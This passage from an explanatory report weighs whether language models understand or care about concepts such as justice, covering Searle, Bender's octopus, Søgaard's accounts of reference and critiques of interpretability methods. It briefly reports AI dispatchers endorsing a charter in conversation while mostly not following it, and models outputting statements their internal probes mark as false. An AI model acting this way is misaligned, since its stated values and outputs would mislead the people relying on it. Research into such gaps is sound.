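Results from small models probably predict the direction of an effect in larger models better than its size. Baines and colleagues found that a few conflicting examples overrode midtraining in models of 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters, so midtraining's weakness doesn't seem to disappear with scale. A model with 4 billion parameters didn't respond to the midtraining at all, which is a reason for caution about drawing conclusions from very small models. The opinion experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and relied on survey questions or short answers. The work on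 o3 and Claude used much more capable models but changed only the later stages of training. None of these experiments altered the pretraining corpus of a frontier model and then followed the model through the months of reward-based training, safety training and revision before release.

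## If a concept is encoded only as numbers, can the model understand it or care about it?

Every stage of training changes a model's parameters, and whatever the finished model computes about justice is arithmetic on lists of numbers. It doesn't follow that justice can't mean anything to the model, or that the model can't care about it, though many people draw both conclusions.

Models store concepts as numbers. Concluding from this that the concepts mean nothing to the model requires a further premise, such as "nothing a system stores purely as numbers can mean anything to it". Concluding that the model can't care about them requires another, perhaps that caring depends on feelings or a living body. Either premise may be true, but it needs an argument.

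### Ink and brain signals

The medium in which something is written doesn't determine what it means. "The court found the sentence unjust" means the same in ink, in chalk or on a computer, and the pen used to write it could also write a shopping list. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists the question of what determines the content of a model's representations as an open problem.

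An activation affects the calculations that follow it, unlike ink on a page, which does nothing until somebody reads it. When researchers steer a model along its fairness direction, for example, its answers change. But a model's output may still get its meaning from the people who write and read text, as ink does. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, quotes Lederman and Mahowald's suggestion that models' text is "derivatively meaningful", because models copy tokens from human writing and combine them in ways that depend on what makes that writing intelligible. In that case, a model could write a good sentence about justice without understanding it.

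Brain signals are a closer comparison. A scientist can record the electrical pulses in a judge's brain as a long list of numbers, and no single pulse looks like justice, yet the judge understands the word. So the fact that a system can be described in numbers doesn't show that it lacks understanding.

That is all the comparison shows, because brains and models differ in many other ways. A brain belongs to a living body and keeps learning from other people and its own actions, while a model's parameters stay fixed after training. *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026) cites a warning from Baria and Cross that the metaphor of the brain as a computer understates the mind's complexity and overstates the computer's wisdom.

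The philosopher John Searle argued that we shouldn't expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand, just as we don't expect a simulated rainstorm to get us wet. One reply is that a computer simulating addition really does add. Much of the dispute is about whether understanding is like addition in this respect or like rain.

### The case against understanding

In 1980, Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters while people outside pass in questions in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but by matching shapes according to the rules, he produces answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that a computer running a program also only matches shapes, and that running a program therefore can't be enough for understanding. Søgaard quotes his conclusion that "no program, by itself, is sufficient for intentionality", which is the property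 of being about something.

A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. His critics accept that he wouldn't understand it, but deny that this settles whether the system he is running would.

The argument also depends on the premise that "syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics," which Søgaard takes from Paul and Patricia Churchland's discussion of it. Syntax here means rules about the forms of words, and semantics means their meaning. The Churchlands rejected the premise. They imagined a person who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is wrong because the magnet's waves are too weak and oscillate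 too slowly to see. Similarly, Searle's sense that shuffling symbols could never produce meaning may only reflect how little of the process one person can imagine. Søgaard treats the premise as an empirical claim that may be true or false.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, who could look up word after word and find only more words. Harnad argued that at least some symbols need to be connected, through the senses, to the things they stand for.

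Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. As TIME retells it, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and gets so good at predicting the replies that it could cut the line and impersonate one of them. In the original paper, the other islander is then attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

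A current chatbot will give sensible advice about a bear and some sticks, so the story no longer predicts behaviour well. The pretraining corpus contains far more about bears than the islanders' messages did. The argument from definitions is harder to dismiss. In working definitions that Bender (2024) repeats, form is something like marks on a page, and meaning is a relationship between form and something outside language. A model that receives only form never receives an example of that relationship, but it might still be able to infer it. People wrote most court reports because something happened in a court, so the text carries traces of events. The main question is how much a learner can recover from those traces.

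Bender still holds the original view. The February 2026 lecture on dehumanization uses the octopus example again and includes the statement that "the meaning is not in the text". Bender argues that communication is a joint activity in which people use language to convey their intentions and work out each other's. In one example, someone wondering whether to take an umbrella asks if it is raining, and a friend says yes. The first person takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, but the friend can truthfully deny having said so. Much of what the "yes" conveys depends on what each person thinks the other is trying to do.

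Readers also imagine the mind of a distant author, so they can find meaning in a chatbot's answer even if nothing intended that meaning. In an interview with Gulan Media (2026), Bender described what language models automate as "mimicry of how people use language". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also rejects "intelligence" as ill-defined, so a model's high scores on intelligence tests wouldn't answer the objection.

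This account is harder to apply to models that act as agents. Suppose a model requests a missing court file from another program, receives the wrong one and rewrites its request more clearly. The model may or may not have intentions in Bender's sense, but its first request had a function, and the model revised the request when it returned the wrong file.

In the lecture, Bender also criticises an argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher who cited Helen Keller's writings as evidence that no single sense is needed to form concepts. She objects that the comparison demeans Deafblind people by likening them to something that isn't human. The comparison is also a weak argument about grounding, because Keller learned the word "water" when her teacher spelled it into one hand while water ran over the other. Her case shows that a person can form concepts without sight or hearing, but she still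 had touch and a teacher.

*What Large Language Models Know* (2024) extends the objection from meaning to knowledge. It argues that models inherit a theory of language in which words get their meaning only from other words, so even their true statements are true by accident. The models can't check a claim against the world. This criticism is fair for a base model answering from memory. It applies less to a model that searches for a document or runs a program before answering, since a failed program, for example, returns an error message from outside the corpus.

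### Roles, structure and history

Søgaard sorts the debate about meaning into five positions:

| Position | Does a model grasp relations between words? | Do its words refer to things in the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Meaning from roles | Yes | No |
| Reference from structure | Yes | Yes, because its internal map resembles the world |
| Reference from history | Yes | Yes, because human use of the words connects it to the world |
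| Reference from feedback | Yes | Only after training on human feedback |

Searle, Bender and Koller hold that models have only syntax. Søgaard suspects all three would accept the second position if pressed, because models are plainly good at relations between words. For example, they can tell that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Models can't have memorised every such inference, because they are too small to store all their training text and can handle text they have never seen.

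Søgaard proposes testing whether a model has a world model, meaning a map of concepts that covers a good part of everyday life and has relations people can recognise. Because the map must be broad, a water clock doesn't count as understanding time. But Søgaard also counts the database Wikidata as a possible world model. Few people would say that Wikidata understands justice, so a model could pass this test without understanding concepts in the sense most of us mean.

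Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role, or how it relates to other concepts, and that many meaningful terms have "no discernible referent at all". This account fits "justice" better than "trumpet". Nobody can point at justice, and a person who knew how it relates to punishment, impartiality, rights and what people deserve would already know most of what the word means.

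Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, define the concept of fairness as everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies it. A child acquires it gradually, for instance by learning that effort deserves reward. They argue that training builds a similar set of connections in a language model, so even a base model already grasps human morality "in concept". Their theory treats both a sign and its object as experiences, which for a model are tokens. This avoids the question of how words connect to real things, but anyone who thinks that connection is the whole problem will see this as a reason to reject the definition.

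According to the third position, a model can work out what words refer to from the structure of their relations to each other. Suppose that in a model trained on English, "cat", "dog" and "car" lie along a line at 0, 1 and 5. The distances between them are 1, 4 and 5. If three unlabelled words in a German model have the same distances, the word that is 1 away from one neighbour and 4 away from the other must be "Hund". Real models have thousands of words and many dimensions, and their structures match only roughly, but Søgaard cites several studies in which researchers used such similarities to match words across languages without a dictionary. Others matched language models' representations to those of image models and to recordings of brain activity.

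Matching "dog" to "Hund" only connects one word to another, which doesn't help someone who has nothing but Harnad's dictionary to learn from. Matching "dog" to its counterpart in a model trained on photographs connects the word to something closer to actual dogs. Søgaard calls this weak reference because it connects the word to a representation of the world rather than to the world itself, but replies that people have no direct access to the world either.

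The mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper objection to this kind of theory in 1928. If we are free to choose which relations count, we can find any structure in any large enough collection of things, so a shared structure means little. Søgaard answers that we can't choose the distances in a model, because the model uses them to draw inferences. In the studies Søgaard cites, models whose structure matched better also did better at their tasks.

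A name works differently. In Søgaard's example, a man is called James because people gave him that name and others picked it up, not because he fits a description of a James. Philosophers such as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that names refer through chains of use like this one. A model trained on what people wrote about James becomes part of the chain, so its "James" refers to the same man even if half of what it outputs about him is false.

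Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who call this difficulty for language models the vector grounding problem, accept that a model's history can connect it to the world, but they don't think contact with text is enough. A smoke alarm's signal stands for fire because people selected the device to carry information about fire, whereas smoke carries that information without standing for fire. Similarly, when human raters reward a model for correctly naming Australia's capital, training favours internal states that track a fact about Australia, and tracking it becomes their function. On this account, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to stand for things in the world. The argument is strongest where raters check facts and weaker where they reward an answer for sounding right.

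Søgaard thinks that tying reference to feedback leads to absurd results. If a base model already performed so well that human feedback left every parameter unchanged, then on this view it would understand language after the feedback but not before. If people then copied both versions, only some of the identical copies would understand. This is odd, but someone who thinks a model's history matters could accept it, because we already say that a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, even though it is identical to a real one.

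The opposite worry is that reference becomes too easy if causal history alone is enough for it. A failed model that learned only to capitalise the first letter after a full stop would have the same causal connection to human writing as a good one. Søgaard therefore proposes a sixth position, in which structure and history both contribute, with structure mattering more for a concept such as colour and history more for a proper name.

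Justice fits neither example neatly. It gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, but people also settle what it means by applying it to cases and arguing about the results. Models can judge new cases that people describe to them, often as most people would, but they rarely observe a case directly. A person in the courtroom might notice that the defendant can't follow the interpreter, while a model that reads the transcript can use that fact only if somebody wrote it down.

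### Are the concepts researchers find real?

So far, both sides have assumed that models contain something worth calling a concept. Weatherby and colleagues doubt this. They object to reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing, and their main comparison is with IQ. Early psychologists such as Charles Spearman used factor analysis, a method that summarises correlations with a few numbers, to extract a single factor from scores on many tests. They then took this factor to be a real quantity, intelligence. But factor analysis will also extract a factor from data on oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers.

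Weatherby and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders, the networks that split activations into features, as a modern form of factor analysis, though the two differ technically. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) explains that an ordinary autoencoder used for compression resembles principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, because it reduces the data to fewer numbers. A sparse autoencoder can instead produce more numbers than it was given. The criticism still applies despite this difference. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, the method assumes that networks store at least some features as directions, so finding directions can't confirm that assumption.

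The labels that language models give to features are another weak point. Weatherby and colleagues collected examples, including one in which "Homer takes us on an epic journey" activated a feature labelled "numeric values and related words". They argue that for every clean example there are hundreds of senseless ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case from inside the field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had deliberately left out the standard correction for testing many points at once. If a scan covers 10,000 points and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will seem to respond by chance. Searching dozens of layers for the one with the best fairness direction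 carries the same risk. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

Causal interventions answer part of this criticism. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and images. When they held the feature at a high level and asked Claude what it was, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Spearman had no comparable way to turn up a person's general intelligence and see whether every test score rose. An artefact of the summary would be unlikely to have such a specific effect, so this is good evidence that the pattern plays a causal role inside the model.

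It is weaker evidence about what the pattern is. A label can be wrong even if the feature has strong effects, and a pattern that dominates the output at an extreme setting may have little effect at its usual one. Other ways of dividing up the same activations might work equally well. Researchers can check some of this by weakening the feature on ordinary text, comparing it with random directions, and running the same procedure on an untrained network. Weatherby and colleagues call the Golden Gate case cherry-picked, and one striking success doesn't show how many of the millions of other features would pass these checks.

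*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from Goodfire, argues that the second network may be unnecessary. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons, the units that make up a network's layers, seemed to respond to jumbles of unrelated things. Cammarata blames this mostly on fixable problems in early image models. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer of one such model easy to interpret. If this holds for language models, as Cammarata believes, researchers could study the network directly rather than a summary of it. Somebody would still have to decide what each neuron responds to, so the problem of labels would remain.

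Even if researchers fully confirmed that a model has a feature for unfairness, that wouldn't refute Searle. He accepted that the rule book in the Chinese room contains real rules that change the answers, but he denied that following them amounts to understanding.

### What Pope Leo's encyclical asks for

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal papal letter, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Weatherby and colleagues report that he calls for a "deepening of scientific research" into AI, including interpretability, because people need to know how AI works before they can make serious ethical judgments about it. He writes that people know very little about models' internal representations because developers don't design every detail of current systems, which are "more 'cultivated' than 'built'".

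The moral judgment in this argument is human judgment about AI. In the passages that Weatherby and colleagues quote, no one credits a model with a conscience or an understanding of justice. They add that the Pope elsewhere criticizes the prospect of machine intelligence and wants humans to retake control.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the bolder remarks at the encyclical's launch. He said that researchers find internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and added, "I don't know what that means". Weatherby and colleagues also trace the language of cultivation to Olah, and complain that the encyclical builds on a field whose researchers don't agree on what internal representations are or how to find them. That disagreement is a good reason not to treat the field's findings as settled, but the encyclical's call for more research doesn't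 depend on settled findings.

### Representing justice and caring about it

Suppose a model reads that a court has convicted an innocent woman. It may represent her conviction as unjust. It may also be disposed to act on that injustice, for instance by recommending an appeal even when the user would prefer to drop the case. Whether the outcome could be good or bad for the model itself is a separate question.

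A propositional attitude is a relation to a statement about the world, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. The woman's lawyer may want "She will go free" to be true, the real culprit may fear it, and a clerk may believe it without caring either way. Finding that statement encoded in a model's activations doesn't show which attitude the model has towards it, if any. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that interpretability should aim to identify the attitudes too, because they are central to how we explain people.

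Understanding and caring can also occur separately in people. A historian can explain when honour required a duel without wanting to fight one. A small child can be outraged at getting less cake than a sibling long before being able to explain what makes a division fair. So proving that models do or don't understand justice wouldn't by itself show whether they care about it.

Experiments can study representation fairly directly, with probes, steering and questions about unfamiliar cases. For example, probes can often separate true statements from false ones, even in models that go on to output the false ones. Experiments can also study dispositions if they test the right behaviour. The AI dispatchers trained on a charter still endorsed it in conversation after they had mostly stopped following it. A better test of whether a model is disposed to act justly would put justice in conflict with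 its task, for example by letting it complete the task only if it hides evidence that would clear somebody. Even a reliable disposition doesn't require feelings, though, since a thermostat can reliably keep a room at 20 degrees without them.

It is much less clear what a model could have at stake. The innocent woman may lose years of her life and the judge may lose sleep, but the model's parameters stay the same whether or not she goes free. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that determines how the parameters change, and nothing in the arithmetic shows that a high reward is good for the model. Some philosophers think that anything with goals that can be frustrated has interests. If they are right, evidence that a model has stable goals is also evidence that it has something at stake. Others think that only things that can feel have interests. On their view, evidence of stable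 goals can't settle whether a model has anything at stake without a theory of which physical systems can feel.

The states Olah described illustrate the difficulty. Weatherby and colleagues object that no one would say a novel creates "functional emotions", and accuse the field of "mistaking a probability distribution for a reasoning soul". Like the comparison with ink, the comparison with a novel fails because a state inside a model can change what the model does next. Researchers might well find a state that appears when a scenario threatens the model and that makes the model more cautious. But a model that predicts human writing has to learn how frightened people talk and act, so we should expect it to contain something like this whether or not it feels anything.

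The model's own reports have the same problem, since "I care about justice" is a likely sentence in human writing and developers train assistants to express good values. Researchers could try to remove every mention of feelings from a corpus, train a model on the rest, and see whether it still reported any feelings. Such reports would be hard to dismiss, but their absence would be little evidence that the model doesn't care, because a model that had never encountered the words for caring might be unable to report it.
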